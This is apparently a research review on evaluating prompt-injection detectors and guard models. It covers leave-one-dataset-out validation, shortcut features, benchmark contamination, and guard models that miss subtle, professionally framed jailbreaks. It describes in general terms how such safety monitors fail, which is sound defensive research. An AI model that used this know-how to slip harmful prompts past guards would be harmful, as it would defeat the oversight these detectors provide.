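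The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. On the raw activations, which the main detector uses, its accuracy was 89.1%.

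Hospital data have the same weakness. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, trained a network on 103,438 heart traces from five sources. The network correctly identified the source from the trace and the patient's age and sex 96.9% of the time, while always guessing the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time.

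These results show that detectors could use the shortcut, but not that they do. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues trained similar probes, which scored above 98% on familiar datasets. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged between 75% and 91% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of two of these sets, the probes correctly passed 96% of one and 98% of the other. Much of what the probes had learned was the phrasing typical of malicious datasets. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

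Single-class datasets cannot explain the whole gap, though. Half of Jayavibhav is malicious, so recognising the source does not help a detector predict the label, yet this dataset has the largest gap in the table. For the five datasets with a real mixture of labels, Fomin found a weighted average gap of 12.5 points, with individual gaps from 3.4 to 22.2. Mixed datasets presumably have their own regularities, such as a style that appears only in the attacks.

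That calculation leaves out a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Including it raises the reported gap to 41.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with the detector's 63.1% accuracy on BIPIA in the main results. Even if cross-validation had classified every BIPIA prompt correctly, the average gap weighted by dataset size would be only about 21 points. The check may have used a different version of the detector, so the official splits are stronger evidence that the gap extends to mixed datasets.

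### Fixes that failed

If particular features of the activations serve as shortcuts, removing them ought to help. To find them, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full detector, *w*, with its weight after leaving out dataset *i*, *w*₋ᵢ, and took the lowest ratio:

retention = minimum over *i* of (*w*₋ᵢ ÷ *w*).

A value near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its value was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted autoencoder features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. But deleting the 14 on Llama changed the average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for their loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

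Seven attempts to improve performance on left-out datasets had little effect. Training the detector against an adversary that tries to identify the source raised the overall score by 0.4 points. Giving more weight to small datasets lowered it by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8. Balancing malicious and benign prompts had no effect. The largest gain was 0.7 points, from zeroing Gemma's 22 shortcut features.

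Before fitting the detector, Fomin tried to erase information about the source dataset from the activations by removing the 16 directions (weighted combinations of activations) that best distinguished the datasets. This lowered the overall score by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps identify attacks, as one would expect when a type of attack appears in only one dataset.

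A later study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), had more success by changing the prompt. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the language model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. Over 13 datasets, nine of which contained attacks, this raised the average AUC on left-out datasets by up to about 4 points. The instruction worked about as well with the class names "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign", although the descriptive names helped when false alarms had to be very rare. The gain was small on Qwen, and David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap.

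### How much of the gap is optimism?

Optimism is the amount by which a score overstates performance on new cases *from the same population*. The official test splits contain such cases, and the detector's AUC on them was 0.997, no lower than in cross-validation. If the population is more prompts from these datasets, the cross-validated score shows no remaining optimism to correct.

The 8.4-point gap between 0.996 and 0.912 is therefore the difference between performance on new prompts from familiar datasets and performance on prompts from an unfamiliar one. Steyerberg draws a similar distinction for very large medical databases in *Validation in prediction research*. With over 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors, average optimism is negligible, and leaving out each part of the data in turn shows how much performance varies between parts.

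People who install a detector need it to work on prompts from unfamiliar sources, since attackers will not take theirs from Jayavibhav. A score of 0.996 is far too high an estimate of performance on such prompts, and a developer who published it as the expected performance in use would mislead buyers. If we treat the 17 datasets as a sample of all possible sources, we should leave out whole datasets rather than individual prompts.

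Leinonen and colleagues tested this method on heart traces from five sources. They trained four kinds of classifier on four of the sources and estimated performance both by ordinary cross-validation and by leaving out one of those four at a time. They then compared the estimates with the real AUC on the fifth source, and repeated the test with each source as the fifth. On average, ordinary cross-validation was too high by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the classifier. Leaving out one source at a time gave average errors between −0.03 and +0.004, although its estimates usually varied more from one test source to another. They warn that the method can be too pessimistic with data from only two or three hospitals, because leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data.

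Seventeen datasets are better than three, but they are very unequal in size. Leaving out BIPIA removes 29% of all the malicious prompts, so the refitted detector has noticeably less training data than the one a developer would install. Medical databases can avoid this problem. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a heart failure study of 871,687 people in 225 general practices, where leaving out one practice would hardly matter.

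The left-out dataset may also be harder. Debray and colleagues list reasons why the populations of medical studies differ, including the rules for admitting patients and disease severity. Prompt datasets differ in similar ways, and their creators may not agree on what counts as malicious. HarmBench's low score could reflect difficult prompts as much as missing training data. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* likewise treats a poor result on an omitted study as a possible sign of a different population. Fomin did not analyze case mix (the make-up of each test set), which is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

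Other biases make held-out accuracy too high. Leaving out HarmBench still leaves AdvBench in the training data, and the two lie close together in the model's activations. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out one dataset also does not remove copies of its prompts from the others. Fomin's audit found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts shared between benign datasets, and Fomin expects the gap to widen if they are removed.

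The choice of what to leave out can make a test too easy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard by leaving out one of four families of attacks meant to extract a system's hidden instructions. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family on average, with no false alarms. But the benign prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector that recognised that pool and flagged everything else would also get a near-perfect score.

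The pooled AUC compares scores from different refits, so it shares the weakness of leave-one-out testing on patients. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) left out single cases from random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, and logistic regression averaged 0.23. Leaving out a wholly malicious dataset shifts the class balance of the training data much further than leaving out one case. Fomin's detector gives the two classes equal total weight in every refit, which should cancel most of that shift.

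However, it does not put all the refits on the same scale. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A detector could therefore rank the prompts within each dataset fairly well and still have a lower AUC when the datasets are pooled. That part of the gap comes from poor calibration rather than poor ranking, but it still matters because a developer has to choose a threshold before the new attacks arrive.

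Fomin also used the leave-one-dataset-out results to choose which layer of Gemma and the Qwen models to read. The left-out datasets therefore influenced the design of the detectors, so the detectors' scores are probably slightly too high. A strict test would require choosing the layer again in each round, using only the remaining datasets.

### The language model stays the same

All 17 refits of the probe use activations from the same finished language model. The attack datasets are public, and Llama, Gemma or Qwen may have trained on some of them. Fomin did not test for this. If Llama's training data included HarmBench, leaving HarmBench out of the probe's training would not undo that exposure. This would be the same error as using all the patients in a study to choose predictors and then cross-validating only the last step.

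Exposure could affect the result. Wang and colleagues mention that researchers also use probes to detect whether a text was in a model's pretraining data, and these probes can work only if the activations carry some trace of that exposure. If the trace makes well-known attacks easier to separate from ordinary prompts, then even 0.912 overstates the AUC for attacks written after the language model was trained. But the benign datasets are also public, so the model may have trained on them too, and exposure to both could leave the AUC unchanged or even lower it.

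To measure the effect, researchers would need either a language model with public training data, so they could sort the prompts into seen and unseen, or attacks and benign prompts written after the model was finished. With new prompts, difficulty would again be a problem, because a lower score could mean that the old prompts were familiar or that the new ones are harder.

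## Guard models on public and new prompts: separating overfitting from harder cases

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. The public prompts include JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a sample of ordinary conversations. All of the models did worse on the new prompts:

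| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
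| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Young's table leaves out the tenth model, a community version of LlamaGuard. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts and the largest drop on the new ones. Young takes this as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because the training data contained them, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination. The gap could also come from differences in the kind of prompt or in the models' abilities.

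The two pools contain different shares of benign prompts: about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that labelled every prompt safe would therefore score 38% on the public pool and 7% on the new one, a gap of almost 32 points that has nothing to do with training data.

These counts have to be partly reconstructed, because the rows in Young's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts, while the stated total is 1,445. The discrepancy is entirely in the benign prompts. A separate table of errors by category implies 800 public harmful prompts and a total of 510 benign prompts. Adding the 135 new harmful prompts gives 1,445, and these counts also reproduce the overall accuracy that Young reports for each model.

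### How medical researchers separate the two

A risk score that does worse at a second hospital may be overfitted to its original patients, or the second hospital's patients may be harder to tell apart by risk. Age predicts death well among people aged 20 to 90 but poorly among people aged 70 to 75. The C statistic would be lower in the narrower group even if the score's probabilities were exactly right.

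Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, distinguish *reproducibility*, which is how well a model performs on new patients from the same population, from *transportability*, which is how well it performs in a different but related one. A test on outside data may measure either, depending on how similar the patients are. They propose three steps:

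1. Measure how much the new patients differ from the original ones.
2. Measure the model's performance on the new patients.
3. Interpret the performance in light of the difference.

The first step is to fit a *membership model*, a logistic regression that uses each patient's predictors and outcome to predict which of the two samples the patient came from. If its C statistic is close to 0.5, the samples have a similar case mix. Researchers can also compare the average and spread of the risk scores in the two samples before converting them into probabilities. A wider spread means more varied patients, who are usually easier to rank.

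Debray and colleagues tried this on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which had a C statistic of 0.79 on the 1,295 patients used to build it. In the first of three new samples, the membership model could barely distinguish the new patients from the original ones (0.56), so the clot model's score of 0.76 mainly measured reproducibility. The other two samples differed more from the original (0.71 and 0.68), and the clot model scored 0.82 and 0.85 on them. That increase was expected because the patients were more varied.

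Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that put numbers on the two explanations. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain how to calculate one of them, the *model-based C statistic*. Researchers take the model's predicted probability for each new patient and draw an artificial outcome from it, so that a patient with a 30% risk "dies" in 30% of the draws. They then calculate the C statistic against these artificial outcomes, using at least 100 draws per patient. The result is the score the model would get on these patients if its probabilities were correct. We can then split the change into two parts:

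original C − new C = (original C − model-based C) + (model-based C − new C).

The first part is due to case mix and the second to the model being wrong about the new patients. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the C statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88 although the model's weights were still right. The model-based C statistic was also about 0.88, so case mix explained the whole drop. In another simulation, the C statistic stayed at 0.92, but the model-based value was 0.96 because the patients were more varied and therefore easier to tell apart, which had hidden a loss of validity.

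They also tested a model that predicts death after brain injury, with an original C statistic of 0.71, on 14 further studies. Its scores in two of them were similar, at 0.68 and 0.69, but the model-based values were 0.69 and 0.77. Case mix therefore explains most of the drop in the first study. In the second, case mix should have raised the score by 0.06, but it fell by 0.02.

Even the second part of the split is not purely overfitting, because predictors may really have different effects in another population, as Debray and colleagues point out. The bootstrap corrections can estimate the overfitting separately, but nobody can apply them to Qwen3Guard without its training data.

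### The gaps on harmful prompts only

Calculating a model-based C statistic requires predicted probabilities, and Young recorded only the guards' labels. But the effect of the difference in the share of benign prompts is easy to remove by comparing sensitivity and specificity separately. Van Amsterdam (2024) notes in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases and specificity only from negative cases, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. For a guard model, sensitivity is the share of harmful prompts it blocks. Accuracy over a whole pool combines the two measures, so it depends on the ratio.

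The ratio of harmful to harmless prompts differs a great deal between the public and new sets. A membership model based only on whether each prompt was harmful would already have a C statistic of 0.66, close to the values for the more distinct samples in the blood clot study.

Young gives each model's accuracy on benign and harmful prompts for both pools together, but not for each pool. The figures below are our own calculation from those published results. If a model's benign accuracy is the same in both pools, then

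harmful accuracy, public = (1,300 × public accuracy − 500 × benign accuracy) ÷ 800

harmful accuracy, new = (145 × new accuracy − 10 × benign accuracy) ÷ 135.

LlamaGuard-3-8B allowed 97.3% of benign prompts. On the public pool, it classified 664.3 prompts correctly, of which 486.5 were benign, so it caught 177.8 of the 800 harmful prompts (22.2%). On the new pool, it classified 36.0 correctly, of which 9.7 were benign, so it caught 26.2 of the 135 harmful prompts (19.4%). The accuracy gap between the two pools is 26 points across all prompts but only 3 points on harmful prompts.

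For Qwen3Guard-8B, with a benign accuracy of 91.2%, the public figure is (1,183 − 456) ÷ 800 = 90.9%. The new one is (49.0 − 9.1) ÷ 135 = 29.5%. Its gap does not shrink at all. The results for all nine models, with gaps calculated before rounding, are:

| Guard model | Public harmful prompts blocked | New harmful prompts blocked | Gap (points) | Young's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50% | 49% | 2 | 6.5 |
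| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 22% | 19% | 3 | 26.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 34% | 25% | 9 | 27.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59% | 50% | 9 | 9.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49% | 23% | 26 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 49% | 19% | 30 | 40.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 83% | 44% | 39 | 37.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 84% | 38% | 46 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 30% | 61 | 57.2 |

The assumption about benign accuracy matters little, because the new pool has only ten benign prompts. Depending on how many of the ten Qwen3Guard got right, its gap on harmful prompts would be between 53 and 62 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B would be between 3 points worse and 6 points better on the new prompts. With only 135 new harmful prompts, the margin of error for LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap is about 7 points, so there may be no real drop.

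*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a general formula for splitting a change in performance into a part due to different cases and a part due to different results on the same kind of case. If "kind" means only harmful or benign, the formula becomes

gap = 0.316 × (benign accuracy − public harmful accuracy) + 0.931 × (public harmful accuracy − new harmful accuracy).

Here 0.316 is the difference between the pools' benign shares, and 0.931 is the harmful share of the new pool. For LlamaGuard-3-8B the two parts are 23.7 and 2.6 points, so the mix of benign and harmful prompts explains 90% of the gap. For Qwen3Guard they are 0.1 and 57.1 points. The change in mix hardly affects the score of a guard that is equally accurate on both kinds of prompt, but it greatly lowers the score of one that allows nearly everything. The tenth model blocked only 4.5% of all the harmful prompts,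 and a chart in Young's paper appears to show a gap of about 31 points for it, very close to the gap for the guard that labels everything safe.

A small gap does not mean that a guard is robust. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed 78% of the public harmful prompts, so its detection rate had little room to fall on new ones. It may not have been built for this test, as about 700 of the 800 public harmful prompts are jailbreaks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that the smaller LlamaGuard-3-1B caught almost none of a set of jailbreaks, and explains that the smaller model's 14 categories of harm do not include attempts to override a model's instructions. LlamaGuard-3-8B does very well on HarmBench's requests for harmful content, where the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives it an F1 score of 99.0 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of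 alarms that are correct.

Young recommends judging guards by their gap rather than their overall accuracy, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely. These two guards blocked the most new harmful prompts, about half, but they also blocked more than a third of the benign ones, so they did little better than blocking prompts at random. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had a gap of 39 points, yet it blocked 44% of the new harmful prompts with a third as many false alarms.

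### What could explain the remaining gap

Qwen3Guard's 61-point gap is far too large to be chance. One possible cause is exposure to the test prompts during training. According to the Qwen team's report, the training data has more than 1.19 million samples. To make them, the team collected seed prompts for each category of harm and had language models write similar ones. The report does not name the sources of the seeds. If some came from public jailbreak collections, the training data would contain both the test prompts and many close copies.

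But the new prompts are also subtler. Young wrote most of them to look like legitimate professional requests, and contrasts them with the openly harmful wording of JailbreakBench. The membership model could still easily separate the two pools if every benign prompt were removed. Medical researchers call a related problem *spectrum bias*, in which a diagnostic test's accuracy varies with the patients it is used on. A test's sensitivity depends on how obvious the patients' illness is, though not on how many of them are ill.

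Young's error rates by category suggest that subtlety matters a lot. The guards together made errors on 9% to 28% of prompts in the JailbreakBench categories, but on 55% to 57% of those in the two jailbreak collections. All of these prompts were public, and some of the jailbreaks had been online since 2022, so being public was not enough to make a prompt easy.

The new prompts vary even more. Young lists five categories, totaling 105 prompts, with error rates from 77% to 97%. Subtracting those errors from the models' totals gives an estimated error rate of 8% to 24% on the other 40 new prompts, depending on which nine of the ten models the category table covers. These 40 are the ten benign prompts and 30 blunter ones, such as direct requests for harm. The guards seem to have handled them about as well as the JailbreakBench prompts, even though they were new.

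That estimate is rough because Young's tables do not match exactly. It also averages over many guards, so it is weak evidence about Qwen3Guard in particular. And some of the blunt prompts may not be new, because one of Young's published samples reuses a jailbreak formula that has circulated online for years. Still, if novelty were the main problem, the guards should have done worse on the blunt new prompts than they did.

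Young also wrote the prompts alone and lists this as a limitation, because an author may favour the kinds of attack they expect to succeed. The labels may also not match a guard's own policy. Two of the samples in the harmful categories concern a shop's return policy, and one is an ordinary household safety question. Qwen3Guard's safety policy has nine categories, including violence, illegal acts and privacy, and none obviously covers asking for a late refund. A guard that labels such a request safe may be following its policy correctly. Young reports almost perfect agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts, but this does not show that they shared the guard's definition of harm.

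Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial", for prompts whose harmfulness depends on the context. Young's description of how the study read the guards' answers mentions only safe and unsafe. How "controversial" is counted can make a large difference. In the Qwen team's own tests, the 8B model's F1 score on one benchmark was 91.4 when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 76.0 when it counted as safe. Subtle prompts are presumably the most likely to get that label.

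On the prompts with a corporate setting, the guards' error rate was 96.8%, but they wrongly allowed only 87.3% of the prompts. The remaining errors seem to be answers that Young's software could not read as either label. Two of the guards sometimes replied to a prompt as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, but protectai-v2 could have scored zero without memorising anything, because it was built to detect prompt injections and JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests for harmful content. *GuardNet* also counts JailbreakBench as unseen, although it is one of the public sets in Young's study.

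### What a matched comparison would need

Reweighting the existing prompts cannot fix Young's comparison. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to patients who resemble those in a target population, so that different studies have a common case mix. This requires the populations to overlap. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) likewise compares a model's performance only on the kinds of cases that both datasets contain. If the public pool has hardly any prompts with a professional setting, there are too few to reweight.

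A better design would vary novelty and subtlety separately, using four groups of harmful prompts: public and blunt, public and subtle, new and blunt, new and subtle. If a guard did worse on new prompts at both levels of subtlety, exposure to the public prompts would be a much more plausible explanation. If it did worse only on subtle prompts, whether public or new, the problem would be difficulty. The public and new sets would need the same share of benign prompts, including harmless requests in the same professional settings as the harmful ones, to check whether a guard can tell the two apart.

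Several people should write the new prompts, following the instructions used for the public set and without seeing how the guards respond. Other people, who do not know which prompts are new, should label both pools by the same written policy. Researchers would then have to test whether the pools are equally hard, ideally on a model that could not have trained on either. If a guard blocks around half of the harmful prompts, they would need about 740 new ones to compare with 800 public ones and measure the gap in block rates to within 5 percentage points.

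Rewording existing prompts keeps the subject matter the same. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase a benchmark of conversations generated from a small set of templates. The main classifier's AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, but a variant's rose from 0.881 to 0.931, so the paraphrases were not harder for every classifier. Paraphrasing shows how much a guard relies on exact wording. But because paraphrases are close copies, a guard that had learned the content of the originals could keep its advantage. The test would then underestimate how much overfitting had inflated the guard's score.

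Test prompts taken from real traffic don't depend on an author's idea of a good attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) built test sets for six new kinds of threat, mostly from messages that none of the tested guards had seen. These messages came from users of a working product, the people a guard has to deal with. But the researchers chose these threats because they were new, so the guards' scores on them are not directly comparable with scores on older public benchmarks.

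## TruthfulQA: building a new test set to match a public one

Young's new prompts were subtler than the public ones, so the guards' lower scores could have come from the added difficulty as much as from earlier exposure to the public ones. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, tried to avoid this problem by matching their new questions to the old ones as closely as possible. They chose TruthfulQA, a public test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, because it is relevant to safety and widely used. They call their new set a *retro-holdout*, a held-out set that researchers write after the original test is public.

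### Why a trivia test counts as a safety test

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Language models learn by imitating human text, so they can learn these false beliefs too. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

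Lin and colleagues worried that such answers would deceive users, especially in medicine and law, and that building bigger models alone would not help. But Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest. They explain that a good score requires background knowledge as well as a tendency to tell the truth, and that developers may have used TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, as a target in post-training. Such training would inflate the scores only if it taught models the answers to these questions without making them more truthful in general.

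### Writing the matching set

Lin and colleagues selected 437 of their questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Haimes and colleagues could not repeat this step because the version of GPT-3 used is no longer available. They worked only with the unfiltered questions and released a matching set for one category, Misconceptions.

The guide by Haimes and colleagues recommends picking a random question from the original test and writing a new one with a similar topic and sentence structure. The new set should have the original's quirks. For example, many TruthfulQA questions begin with "What", and "I have no comment" is almost always the right answer when it is an option. Writers should avoid facts and cultural references newer than the original test. The researchers used no language models to write their questions, in case doing so biased the results.

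Haimes and colleagues then ran four tests and accepted the new set only if none gave a p-value below 5%. Each test has a null hypothesis that would be true if both sets came from the same population. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if that null hypothesis is true.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Models older than TruthfulQA score the same on both sets | GPT-NeoX-20B: −1.3 ± 2.8 points; Babbage-002: −1.2 ± 7.4; Davinci-002: −3.3 ± 8.0 |
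| Trained classifier | It identifies an entry's set 50% of the time | 53.7% |
| Human judges | They pick out the new entry 33.3% of the time | 31.3% |
| Embedding similarity | Entries are as similar to each other in one set as in the other | p-value of 6.7% |

The difficulty test uses models trained before TruthfulQA came out. These models are a *negative control* because they cannot have seen the public questions. Any gap between their scores on the public and new test sets must therefore come from differences between the questions or from chance.

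For the classifier test, Haimes and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to tell old entries from new, and measured its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. For the human test, 23 paid participants studied ten labelled entries from each set. Each participant then saw ten groups of three entries and tried to pick the new one in each. GPT-4o scored 28.0%, no better than the participants.

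An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Haimes and colleagues averaged the similarity between all pairs of entries within each set, then shuffled entries between the sets at random to see how often chance produced a result as extreme. The p-value of 6.7% is slightly above the limit.

### How much the scores were inflated

Haimes and colleagues tested twenty models on both sets and subtracted each model's score on the new questions from its score on the old ones. The largest difference was 16 percentage points. It was 13.1 points for ChatGPT, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

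If the two sets come from the same population, this difference estimates optimism directly. Unlike the mixture formula, it does not require knowing which items the model has seen. It also includes indirect effects of publication, such as the winner's curse when a developer chooses the version of a model that scores best on TruthfulQA. Young's gap included all of these effects plus an unknown amount of extra difficulty.

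Of the three models compared, those that reproduced more TruthfulQA text from memory had less inflated scores. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (2024), Deng and colleagues had hidden one wrong answer option in TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in. Mistral 7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 15% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and ChatGPT in 10%, but ChatGPT's score was the most inflated and Mistral 7B's the least. Haimes and colleagues rightly say that three models are too few to establish a pattern.

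### Passing the tests does not prove a match

A p-value above 5% means the test did not detect a difference, but a test with few questions could easily miss a large one. The margin for Davinci-002 allows a difference in difficulty of up to about 11 points. If the new set were harder by that much, difficulty could explain all of GPT-4's inflation. This assumes the ±8.0 is a 95% margin. If it is one standard error, like the error bars in the paper's chart of inflation, the range is about twice as wide.

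GPT-NeoX-20B has a much smaller margin, ±2.8 points. But this matches the figure the paper gives elsewhere for random variation in the model's TruthfulQA score, so it may not include the variation that comes from which questions the authors happened to write.

An equivalence test would be more convincing. Researchers would choose the largest difference they could tolerate, say 3 points, and accept the new set only if the whole confidence interval for the difference fell within that limit. Even if a model scored 50% on both sets, the test would need about 2,100 questions in each to pass, and TruthfulQA has only 817. Adding more old models would help only a little, because they would all answer the same questions.

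The p-values may also be too favourable. Haimes and colleagues expect a new set to fail the tests at first, and they provide tools for finding and revising the entries that distinguish it from the public set. Revising a set until it passes is a form of overfitting to those tests, so the final p-values measure apparent performance.

The old models are also weak, so one could score equally on two sets that differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-4. Haimes and colleagues compare such a model to a schoolchild taking two mathematics exams, one covering all school years and the other combining the earlier years with university material. The child would get similar marks on both, but a good school-leaver would do much worse on the second. The researchers gave the old models worked examples and several guesses to raise their scores, but this cannot show how a much stronger model that had not seen the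 public test would have done.

Copying the original's quirks also leaves some errors undetected. A University of Utah project, *Judging by the cover*, found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. A model that favours answers beginning with "No" would score higher on both the original and a faithful copy. The measured inflation could then be zero even though both scores overstated the model's truthfulness.

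Finally, parts of the new set went online at the start of 2024, so it is valid only for models with an earlier training cutoff, and no current leading model has one.

### GSM1k: larger, but less closely matched

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did the same for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write new problems with the same number of steps as the originals and discarded any that a second person solved differently. They then selected 1,205 problems whose answers were similar in size to the originals' and called this set GSM1k.

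People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder. Two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also scored about the same on both sets, though both are weak at arithmetic.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. An earlier version of the paper reported drops of up to 13%, a figure other papers still quote. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

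Haimes and colleagues applied their tests to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public. The classifier could tell them from GSM8k slightly better than chance, and the embedding test gave a p-value of 3.0%, so GSM1k would not have qualified as a retro-holdout. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the two sets are highly similar but not identically distributed. But GSM1k's size makes its results more precise. For a model that solves 70% of the problems, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.6 points, so an 8-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. A small set gives less precise results but passes similarity tests more easily.

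The two studies disagree about the leading models, and the subject matter may explain why. Someone who practises arithmetic gets better at new arithmetic problems. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models generalise in this way even if they have seen GSM8k, and they point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. TruthfulQA questions mostly test separate facts, so knowing the truth about broken mirrors does not help with a question about heart attacks. It is unclear how much learning to refuse some harmful requests helps a model refuse new ones.

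### Safety tests with a practice set and a hidden set

The surest way to get a matching set is to split the questions at random before publishing any of them, because then no one has to prove afterwards that the two parts come from the same population. The industry consortium MLCommons did this for its safety test, AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same pool and covering 12 kinds of hazard. Developers can request the practice set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for grading. It also has reserve prompts to rotate into the official set and check for overfitting.

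The difference between a model's practice and official scores would be a good estimate of how much the practice score overstates its safety. Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the practice prompts and 2.0% of the official ones. The practice score would then understate the failure rate by a quarter. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.33 percentage points, small enough to detect this 0.5-point difference.

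However, MLCommons does not publish the comparison. Its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, gives each system a grade from Poor to Excellent but no practice score. It also lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit their results.

Publishing both scores would still leave two problems. First, suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a single seed prompt. If variants ended up in both sets, the difference between the scores would underestimate the optimism, as happens with near-duplicates in cross-validation. Second, MLCommons fine-tuned some of the automatic graders on answers to practice prompts. Those graders may judge answers to these prompts more accurately, which could create a gap between the scores even for a model that had seen neither set.

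Safety tests that publish both scores are hard to find. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, has a public set for development and a private one for evaluation, and acknowledges that the arrangement protects only results its authors can rerun. The clearest published comparisons are for tests of ability:

- *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public and 500 private tasks. Scores on the public half ranged from 0.8 points lower to 9.6 points higher. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher and Anthropic's 4.8.
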